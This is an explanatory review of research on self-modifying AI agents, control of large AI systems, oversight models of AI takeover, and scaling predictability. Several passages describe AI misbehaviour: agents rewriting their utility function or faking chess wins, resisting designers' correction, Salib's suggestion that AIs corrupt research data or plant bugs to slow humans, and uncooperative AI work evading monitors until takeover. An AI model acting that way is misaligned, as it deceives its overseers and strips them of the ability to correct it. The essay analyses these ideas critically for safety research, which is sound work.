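Their example is a chess agent that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. To put numbers on this, suppose the agent earns 1 for each win and 0 for each loss, and each game counts for 90% as much as the one before. Winning every game forever would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that the agent now wins 60% of its games, but would stop trying and lose them all after the rewrite.

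| Type of agent | How it values the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its changed self would act | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

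Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a goal that any situation satisfies is always optimal. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, although it might equally be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent can make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its code, but every version acts optimally by the original goal. This guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later version could contain bad behaviour for situations that never arise.

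They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they define that agent as one that maximises its original utility. Comparing the three agents is more informative than the theorem. Omohundro's argument holds only for the realistic agent, so an intelligent agent can be expected to preserve its goals only if it foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goal.

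Even then, the agent might cheat without changing its utility function, by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. Keeping its goals also causes trouble whenever they are not quite what people want. If the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist their correction. If it is supposed to learn human values by updating its utility function, it will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The agent's goals are therefore more predictable, but the agent is somewhat harder to control.

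### Whether a changed agent can still learn

An agent might keep its goals and still lose the ability to learn from evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. For example, a coding agent might edit its own methods until the visible tests pass. Each edit raises its score on a limited set of tests, but the edits may also widen the range of programs it can produce so much that passing those tests is only weak evidence that a program works in other cases.

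The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that range. It is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent labels points on a line as plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree up to d have a VC dimension of d + 1. With degree 9, the agent can match any labels on ten points, even labels from coin flips, so a perfect match on ten points is no evidence about the eleventh. But raising the degree never makes the best fit worse, so an agent that looks only at fit has no reason to stop raising it.

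Their condition for learning to remain possible is that the set of all rules the agent could reach through changes it would choose to make has a finite VC dimension. Some number of examples is enough to learn reliably, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this condition holds.

Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately doesn't necessarily limit that of all the versions the agent can reach. A version that can express only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if the agent can move to any of infinitely many such versions, their combined set of rules may have an infinite VC dimension.

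A real computer always meets the condition in its strict form, because with N bits of memory it can hold at most 2^N different rules, which limits the VC dimension to at most N. But meeting the condition doesn't ensure a useful guarantee. The guaranteed error margin shrinks roughly as √(K/m), where K is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples. Leaving out constants, 1,000 examples give a margin of about 0.1 when K is 10, but a useless margin of 1 when K is 1,000. In practice, the VC dimension of the rules the agent can reach has to stay small compared with the number of examples.

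Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two tests. The new version must stay within a set of rules whose VC dimension people have capped in advance, and it must beat the old version on separate validation data by a margin of 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely error in measuring either version's score, and τ is the real improvement required. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, a version that errs on 20% of the validation examples can be replaced only by one that errs on 13% or fewer. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least one point, so the agent can make only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the lowest achievable error is 5%, the agent can make at most 15, unless people raise the cap as more data arrive.

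The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. If it can edit the gate, those edits need their own safeguard, and Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this regress. No one has a dependable way to compute the cap for an agent that changes its tools, memory and workflow together. The theorems also assume that the examples are independent draws from a source that never changes, but an agent's actions influence the data it sees.

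*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to safety. Human feedback, written principles and adversarial testing all give a system a finite number of corrections, which it has to generalise. If self-edits expand its range without limit, the corrections may stop generalising. But a system that loses its worst-case guarantee may still be able to learn. Large neural networks already generalise much better than worst-case bounds predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes an agent whose utility includes a bonus for greater range.

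One way to respect the limit is to let the agent change very little of itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents an architecture that freezes the underlying model and confines self-modification to a small add-on and the software around the model. Each change needs a statistical certificate that stays valid no matter when the tester stops collecting data. However, these checks can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces.

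### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The two drives Omohundro describes, to improve itself and to preserve its goals, can conflict if an agent cannot be sure what an improved version of itself would do. The agent then has the same problem with its successor that people have with AI.

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses an economic model in which any agent can seize whatever a weaker agent holds. Switching on an AI creates a control problem if its interests differ from its creator's, it is stronger than its creator, and it would use more resources than its creator and everyone weaker have. Gans then considers a powerless AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He assumes that it can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would spend everything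 on gaining more power and leave nothing for paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on.

Promising to hand over the proceeds would not help, because the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough power. It might keep accumulating power instead of switching itself off.

The paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI to find new materials for paperclips, because the model assumes that a research AI cannot seize anything. That assumption looks doubtful outside the model, since good research can lead to new ways of acquiring resources. Gans also leaves open whether an AI could reprogram itself, without a separate specialist, and bind its new version to the old goals. If it could, his result would no longer hold, and the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues is an AI of this kind.

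Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a trained system could not easily bind itself in this way. Training rewards a system for certain results, but the system may come to value something that only accompanied those results. Suppose an AI was rewarded for making paperclips and learned to value bending metal. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it competes with the original for the world's metal. The original cannot copy its real goal into the successor because that goal is spread across billions of weights it cannot interpret. Even exact copies may be rivals if each values only the metal it bends itself.

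An experiment that Salib describes supports the main step in this argument. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to open chests in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before it opened the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value keys.

Whether an AI refrains from improving itself also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks the one given here is the most likely, because each ability seems to require most of what the previous one requires. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. Other orders look more dangerous, but several are likely only if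 alignment is easy, in which case people could probably solve it too. As evidence, Salib notes that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. But people who understand the risk keep building more capable AI, which counts against his view that an AI would stop.

Both arguments concern an AI that decides for itself whether to improve, but at present companies usually make that decision. A company's engineers can train a new model without considering the old model's preferences. If the old model helps, the company can divide its share of the work into small tasks, such as speeding up a script or writing tests, and a model that would refuse to build its successor might still do every one of them. If it did refuse, the company could retrain it or use another model, and would have reason to because its competitors would not wait. An automatic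 search that keeps whichever version scores highest can run without any agent that understands the risk.

Salib accepts much of this. He predicts a plateau only if the AIs get to decide, and he warns that people could build AI beyond human level themselves or with narrow AI tools. For their restraint to work, AIs would have to restrain people too, and he suggests that they might corrupt research data or plant bugs to slow human progress. He sees this as a way AIs could save people from themselves. But a system that sabotages its developers' work is out of their control, even if it has a good reason. Self-restraint is therefore reassuring mainly when an AI would otherwise improve itself against its developers' wishes.

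### How well trained language models fit

Most of these theories assume an agent that has a definite utility function and chooses the action that ranks highest under it. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, and the reward they use in training need not match what the model learns to pursue. A model may also pursue different aims under different instructions. Researchers can't tell whether a model keeps its goals when it rewrites itself unless they know what those goals are, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the weights.

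Löb's obstacle hardly affects such a model, because the model acts without first requiring a proof, so it also lacks the assurance a proof would give. The obstacle matters more to engineers who want a formally verified system to approve its own successors.

The results of Everitt and colleagues apply only to changes that the agent chooses, so they do not cover retraining by a company or a learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour by a fixed rule. An agent that edits its own memory or instructions is a closer match. If it saves the note "skip the slow tests" to finish today's job, without working out how the note will affect later jobs, it most resembles the ignorant agent. For agents like this, accidental drift is a more natural worry than a deliberate defence of their goals. A language model could still deliberately resist change without having a utility function, because it learns from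 text in which people defend their values and argue against being changed.

Wang and colleagues describe current practice more accurately, because developers and agents choose changes by their scores on limited tests. Salib's account of goals that nobody can read also fits trained models well, but these models bear little resemblance to the AI he describes, which decides whether to improve itself.

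Everitt and colleagues' theory could fit future models better. They suggest that agents may approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent, and a model that pursued long-term aims more consistently would be closer to their realistic agent. But they don't prove that training a larger model brings it closer to that agent.

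## Models of control in large systems with many interacting parts

Theories of self-rewriting agents treat an AI system as a single decision-maker, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model, connected to tools, memories, reviewers and customers that all affect one another. Researchers studied control in power stations, navies and other large systems decades before language models existed. They and the researchers who have since modeled AI systems using similar ideas disagree about whether a large system is hard to control because of the number of its parts, the range of things it can do, or how fast it changes.

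### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a basic limit on control, the law of requisite variety. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel.

Suppose eight different disturbances can hit a system, the controller has two responses, and for either response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The controller must use one of the responses for at least four of the disturbances, and those four lead to four different outcomes. Even the best possible controller therefore leaves at least four possible outcomes, while perfect control would leave one.

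*Ashby Ch 11*, an online commentary on Ashby's book, gives the general rule that the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Eight disturbances and two responses therefore leave at least four outcomes. In bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, this is 3 − 1 = 2. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which is passive absorption such as insulation provides. One bit of buffering would reduce this minimum from four outcomes to two.

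The arithmetic behind Ashby's law of requisite variety is beyond dispute, so any argument from the law depends on whether its conditions hold. Different disturbances must produce different outcomes when the controller responds to them in the same way, and people must care about the differences. The count of responses must also include every sequence of actions the controller can take over time. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, but it copes with many kinds of weather because a degree either way is acceptable and it can choose again every minute, which gives it 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences in ten minutes.

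A controller needs to know which response to choose, as well as having enough responses available. For example, a supervisor who can't tell sound code from sabotaged code won't know how to respond, however many options they have. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives this as a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how well anyone can regulate. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) connects the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove.

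A controller can limit what an AI system may do, so it does not need a separate response to everything the system could do. Ashby's law of requisite variety therefore does not show that a system is uncontrollable just because it can do more things than any supervisor can answer. Suppose an agent can attempt 1,000 different actions and a filter permits eight of them. The filter blocks the other 992 with a single response, and the outcome is always that nothing happens. The law's condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes fails for all 992. Liu and Xu describe a similar change in aviation, where autopilots and fly-by-wire controls turned pilots from direct operators into people who set boundaries. Ashby also discussed what he called the very large system, which, according to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, people must regulate without ever knowing the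 whole of it.

An agent with eight permitted actions is less useful than one with 1,000. A short list can also allow a lot of variety. "Send an email" is one entry, but it covers every possible email. The law is still useful here because the supervisors have to deal with whatever variety the filter lets through.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, proved under broad conditions that a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. The theorem applies only to these best regulators, so it doesn't show that people must be able to model an AI to control it. Safety often requires much less than the best possible regulation; a fuse, for example, cuts off a dangerous current without modelling the appliance.

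Nobody knows how to count the disturbances a real company faces. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to human institutions "more art than science", and that description seems to fit AI systems too.

### Normal accidents

Limits on individual actions may not prevent harm that arises from interactions between parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote about such harm in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed the cooling system stopped, and a valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. An indicator light went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They also believed that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and part of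 the core melted.

Perrow explained some accidents in large systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways their designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff usually have time to fix a timetable error. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact. Perrow thought that systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, would have some accidents that no design could prevent. He called these "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one can interact with the rest of the system.

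He also thought the two properties require contradictory kinds of management. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so it requires central command and drilled responses, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate what they don't understand.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations manage both. In the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers command by rank during routine work. When jets are landing, authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without fear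 of punishment.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons command looked like a high-reliability organisation because it had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or war. But Sagan found a series of near misses, some of them made more dangerous by safety measures. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there to confirm whether anyone had attacked the base. If a bomb had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack on the base.

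Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow did not predict an accident rate, so a long safe record doesn't prove him wrong, and the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records. The near misses Sagan documented give Perrow more support than the clean record alone suggests, but they also show that people caught the problems in time.

Aircraft carrier crews rely on equipment that changes slowly enough for their training to stay current, so their methods may not transfer to agents that rewrite their own tools many times a day. Developers have more control over how tightly agents are coupled. If one agent pays invoices based on another agent's email summaries, a one-day hold on payments gives someone time to notice a bad summary, though it reduces the speed that made the agents attractive.

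### Whether self-maintaining machinery would evolve out of control

Perrow was writing about systems that people design and maintain. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, consider machinery that maintains and adapts itself. They argue that it would eventually evolve beyond any controller, including one built into it. Ellen presented the case to AI researchers in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023). They call the process "substrate-needs convergence", because they expect the machinery to converge on whatever its physical material, or substrate, needs in order to last and spread. The AI does not have to want power or deceive anyone for this to happen. In outline, the argument has six steps:

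1. *AI systems will come to maintain and reproduce themselves without people.* They would run the mines, chip factories and power stations they depend on. No law of physics rules this out, but people would have to build most of it first, and they could decide not to. Ellen's own conclusion, that nobody should build such machinery, assumes that they still have this choice.

2. *The machinery will keep varying.* It learns, its hardware wears out, and its surroundings change. But evolution needs variations that pass to the next generation. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky discussed machines that copy themselves from encrypted instructions, where one wrong bit scrambles the whole text. Copying errors would then produce duds instead of mutants. This protects against accidental errors, but not against learned changes that the designers want the machine to keep.

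3. *Variants that happen to persist and spread will become more common, whatever anyone intended.* This follows if the variations are inherited. However, the direction depends on what does the selecting. Dog breeders have produced animals that suit people because breeders choose which dogs reproduce. While people choose which AI systems to copy, systems spread by satisfying them, or by appearing to.

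4. *The machinery's needs will differ from human needs.* Machines don't need breathable air, and chip factories use heat and chemicals that would kill people. The difference is real, but it need not lead to conflict if the machinery stays small. Machinery that expands without limit would eventually compete with people for land and energy.

5. *No controller can detect and correct all the machinery's effects on the world.* It would have to sense each effect, predict the consequences and correct them, and it can't model the whole environment. The reply to requisite variety applies here too. A controller may not need to track every effect if it can keep a few quantities, such as air quality and temperature, within safe limits.

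6. *The uncorrected effects will add up until people cannot survive.* A leaking boat sinks only if water comes in faster than the pump removes it. Landry and Ellen have a reason to expect the effects to push in one direction, which is that selection favours whatever suits the machinery. But they have not shown that the effects would build up faster than a controller could correct them.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years or more by storing many digital copies and comparing them to correct errors. Landry and Ellen can reply that a perfectly preserved goal does not control every physical effect of the machinery that pursues it. This reply is reasonable, but it does not supply the rates that their sixth step needs. As it stands, their argument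 identifies a way to lose control over a long period but does not prove that control is impossible.

### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, quantifies a similar contest over a much shorter period. David Johnston, the main author, wanted to know whether AI systems that build other AI systems would remain mostly cooperative.

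The model divides the AI labour used to build future AI into two pools. Work is uncooperative if a later audit with better tools would flag it and it tends to make successors behave in the same way. All other work is cooperative. The division applies to tasks, so an AI system that cheats on 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools. Human labour stays constant and matters less as AI labour grows.

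People and cooperative AIs sometimes produce uncooperative successors by accident, for example through careless training. EleutherAI calls this leakage and estimates that it accounts for about 6.2% of what people and cooperative AIs produce. Leakage goes only toward uncooperative systems, because neglect rarely makes a system more cooperative.

Uncooperative work also leads to more uncooperative work. Dan Hendrycks has argued that uncooperative AIs would probably spread more effectively than cooperative ones. EleutherAI treats this as an open question and assumes that both spread equally effectively, based partly on Christiano's "strategy-stealing" assumption that each side can copy any successful method the other finds.

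Monitoring counteracts the pool of uncooperative AIs. Let m be the stock of audits, filters and corrected training data, and let e be the stock of ways misbehaviour can escape notice. Monitors then observe a share m/(m + e) of all misbehaviour, which EleutherAI estimates is 50% today. Developers still have to fix what they observe, and in the model they have observed and fixed only an estimated 28%. Uncooperative AIs add to e deliberately, but e also grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor.

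The equations can be worked through for 100 units of AI labour, ignoring human labour:

| | If 5% is uncooperative | If 25% is uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative work | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Uncooperative work reproducing itself | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Share of both that developers catch and fix | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative work that remains | 7.8 | 24.0 |
| All new work, after filters discard some of what they catch | 97.9 | 96.1 |
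| Uncooperative share of new work | 8% | 25% |

At today's estimated uncooperative share of 5%, 8% of new work is uncooperative, so the share rises. As it rises, developers catch less of the uncooperative work because a larger pool of it produces more ways to hide. The share settles at about 25%, where new work has the same mix as existing work. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. On its central path, the share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to building AI.

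Small changes in the assumptions lead to very different results. The uncooperative share stays below 10% if leakage is half the estimate, if uncooperative work reproduces itself about 30% less effectively, or if developers triple their monitoring. Fixing known problems six times faster also keeps it below 10%, but even extremely fast fixing leaves a share of about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't observed. Johnston's companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, reports that making uncooperative work just 3–4% better at reproducing itself leads to a complete takeover.

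There is little evidence for the starting values. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6–4.8% of its models' real use, depending on the model. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in only fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios. EleutherAI chose 2.5% as the observed rate and doubled it to 5%, assuming that monitors detect half of all misbehaviour. It then derived the leakage rate by assuming that today's share is close to equilibrium.

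It also treated all of this misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although Johnston writes that "almost none" of it is today and expects that to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share settles at around 1.5%. Changing that one assumption could therefore turn the central result from a serious warning into a fairly reassuring forecast. Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions.

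The model may be more useful for deciding what to measure. EleutherAI ran it many times with different plausible values, and the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. When AI and human labour became equal, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today in some runs, and 60% of those ended well, compared with 29% of the runs where it was higher. Observed misbehaviour is therefore a helpful warning sign, but for every run that ended well, there was one that ended badly even though its observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

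To estimate how much monitors miss, EleutherAI proposes testing old models with new audits. If newer audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, earlier ones have probably found most of it. A reader of Johnston's post objected that a new audit might report more misbehaviour because it makes more false accusations. This is a serious problem for the method unless auditors also track false accusations. The control model itself assumes that cooperative work is never corrected by mistake.

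The model also assumes that nobody changes policy as misbehaviour rises, which probably makes it too pessimistic about high shares. On the other hand, it keeps the rates of leakage and reproduction constant. When EleutherAI let them fluctuate, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a brief surge can do more lasting harm than a brief lull does good.

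EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* responds to the worry that deceptive AIs would make any such forecast useless. It argues that deception distorts measurements before it changes the underlying rates of leakage and reproduction. This is plausible, but researchers have to estimate those rates from the same measurements.

### Whether a fixed share of effort is enough

EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that giving oversight a fixed share of effort determines whether it keeps up with capability in the long run. The paper mainly studies when AI that automates its own research would reach runaway growth, but one extension of its model compares the growth of capability and oversight. In that extension, the exponents in the growth equations determine which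 outpaces the other in the long run, and the share of effort given to oversight matters only when the exponents are exactly balanced.

Suppose that after t years, capability is proportional to t³ and oversight is proportional to t². The ratio of oversight to capability then falls as 1/t. If developers triple oversight at every date, the ratio takes three times as long to fall to any given level, but it still falls. The extra time could be valuable, especially if people use it to find methods of oversight that grow faster.

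Delay has a larger effect in another extension, where any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Li and colleagues say their numerical illustrations are not forecasts of AI development.

### Li and Lu's condition for keeping control

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, preprint, November 2026) combines requisite variety with the race. A bifurcation is a point where a small change makes a stable state appear or vanish. In the model, capability takes off at one bifurcation and control suddenly collapses at another.

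They measure the variety of a system's behaviour in bits. If the system has a scope of M possible tasks and can do a fraction S of them, its variety is log₂(1 + MS). A system that can do all of 1,023 tasks has a variety of 10 bits. The gate, which here means the whole apparatus that permits or blocks the system's actions, must be able to distinguish at least that much variety. Its coverage decays as staff leave and tests go out of date, so people have to keep investing in it. Control holds if

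*(decay rate × variety + growth of variety) / oversight investment < 1.*

Oversight investment is the number of bits of coverage that people add in each period. Suppose variety and coverage are both 10 bits, the decay rate is 0.1 and investment is 1.5 bits. Coverage loses 1 bit to decay and gains 1.5, so it grows by 0.5 bits in that period. If the system's variety grows by 0.2 bits, the gate keeps up, and the ratio of decay plus variety growth to investment is (1 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.8. If variety grows by 1 bit, the gate falls behind, and the ratio is (1 + 1)/1.5 ≈ 1.33.

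Within a fixed scope, variety stops growing once the system can do every task. With no growth, the ratio in the example falls to 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, so the gate should be able to hold again. But Li and Lu assume that a gate that has fallen behind also weakens faster, for example because its staff and tests become less effective.

Suppose this erosion adds another 0.1 to the decay rate. A gate that never fell behind needs an investment of just over 1 to stay above 10 bits, but one that has fallen behind now loses 0.2 of its coverage each period and needs more than 2. With an investment of 1.5, its coverage settles at 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 bits and never catches up. Two companies with identical systems and budgets could therefore end up in different states because one let its oversight slip during a period of rapid growth.

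Li and Lu conclude that scope, not capability, limits how much oversight a system can need. This conclusion follows partly from their definition of capability as a fraction that can't exceed 1, which means the maximum can depend only on scope. Below that maximum, a more capable system needs more oversight in their model. More capable systems also tend to be given broader tasks, so capability and scope are hard to separate in practice.

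The cost formula may also understate how quickly upkeep costs rise with scope. In the formula, doubling the scope from about 1,000 tasks to 2,000 adds one bit to the variety, which raises the cost of upkeep by only 10%. Li and Lu acknowledge that measured audit costs rise faster, as a power of scope. If cost rose with the square root of scope, the same doubling would raise it by about 41%.

They have some evidence about reviewers, but none of it tests the condition itself. In two trials of medical peer review, a single reviewer caught between 21% and 30% of errors. At those rates, they calculate, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss only 5%. They also examined 60 accepted code changes from each of four large open-source projects and found an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change. The comparison is weak, because catching errors in medical papers differs from reviewing code,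 and software projects also run automatic tests.

The paper's condition is a clear way to organise a question, but no one has estimated the rates of decay, erosion or investment for a real organisation, and the numbers in the worked example have no empirical basis. Li and Lu say nobody has yet verified any of their claims on a real system. The paper is a preprint, and Li works for Aufkenn Technologies.

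Li and Lu's requirement that the gate be independent of the system has better support from engineering. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, relied on its own software for safety checks that earlier machines had carried out in hardware. Li and Lu argue that most alignment work makes a system more likely to obey its gate but doesn't make the gate independent. They also predict that narrowing a system's permitted actions would let the same budget cover a wider scope, which an experiment could test. They treat the productivity of oversight as constant. If more capable AI systems were also better auditors, as supporters of nested oversight hope, oversight might keep pace indefinitely.

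### Size, scope and speed of change

| Account | What does most of the damage | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Scope, as the number of different disturbances | Permitted actions, buffering, available information |
| Perrow | Hidden interactions in a system where failures spread quickly | Connections between parts, delays |
| Landry and Ellen | Continued change in machinery that maintains itself | Whether to build it |
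| EleutherAI | Bad behaviour that reproduces itself faster than developers catch it | Monitoring and repair |
| Li and Lu | Scope, which sets the cost of upkeep, and speed, which can cause a collapse | Scope, investment, pace of growth |

In all of these accounts, size alone does little to make a system harder to control. A thousand identical copies of an agent that only converts invoices add almost no variety, although they may all make the same mistake at once. A much smaller group of agents that exchange free text and write one another's tools is harder to control, according to both Ashby's and Perrow's accounts. Size matters mainly because larger systems tend to have wider scope and more connections, and EleutherAI also assumes they are harder to observe.

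The models differ most clearly on the effect of speed. In Li and Lu's condition, a gate that could handle a slow rise in variety fails if the same rise happens fast enough. EleutherAI's model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a fast takeoff reaches the same uncooperative share as a slow one, only sooner.

This holds only if monitoring and repair speed up along with everything else. EleutherAI estimated from Anthropic's published audits that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months, while AI labour doubles about every five months. If AI labour began doubling every two and a half months and repairs stayed at their present pace, developers would get half as much repair done per doubling. In EleutherAI's model, a repair rate below the central estimate leads to a complete takeover, so speed would matter a great deal there too. The danger of faster change therefore depends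 largely on how much oversight is still done at human speed.

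## Measurements of how predictable models are as they grow

The models of control in large systems depend on rates that nobody has measured well. Researchers have better data on predictability, because they can train one design at many sizes, or ask one model the same question many times, and compare the results. They can forecast a model's average performance well, but they are much worse at forecasting a particular ability, the result of a single run or a rare failure.

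### What scaling laws predict well

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model assigned a probability of 50% to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. At 5%, the loss is about 3.0. Developers average the loss over millions of tokens.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate the average loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

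*loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.*

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E and the other values from small training runs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by international experts, cites forecasts that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The computing power needed for training is proportional to N × D, so developers could use the increase to multiply both by √125 ≈ 11.2. If a and b are both 0.3, each of the last two terms shrinks to 11.2^−0.3 ≈ 0.48 of its old value, so the part of the loss above E falls by about half.

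The inputs to this calculation are less certain than the formula. The same report cites projections that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year, which compounds to a gain of between 16-fold and 1,300-fold over four years.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls smoothly as scale increases over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. The smooth trend held, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that weights and data should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained several early models on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most in small models.

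Lourie and colleagues think the main difficulty is tuning, the search for good training settings such as how fast the weights change. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible, but with 256 the forecast was accurate. Larger models were also less sensitive to the settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did.

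In this respect, growth makes models more predictable. But the test model was only about eight times larger than the largest model used for the fit, and Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

### Why particular abilities are harder to foresee

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any one ability. A model can get better at predicting common phrases without getting better at chemistry. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore have very different abilities.

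In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, beyond which scores rose steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks.

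Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, a steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden jump in whole answers:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer's reply helps explain some jumps and gives forecasters a smoother measure to track. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a ten-digit account number can't use one with only nine correct digits. Lourie and colleagues summarise later work as showing that careful scoring removes some of the irregular behaviour but not all of it. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls with size before it rises. An earlier study by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

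*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, similarly reports that developers can predict overall loss before training but can't extrapolate individual capabilities in the same way, because of abrupt changes during training. Abilities generally appear at similar stages when researchers repeat a training run, but some runs differ substantially, so a single run is an unreliable basis for a forecast. The review also describes more encouraging work in which signals inside a model predicted whether further training on narrow data would make it misbehave more broadly.

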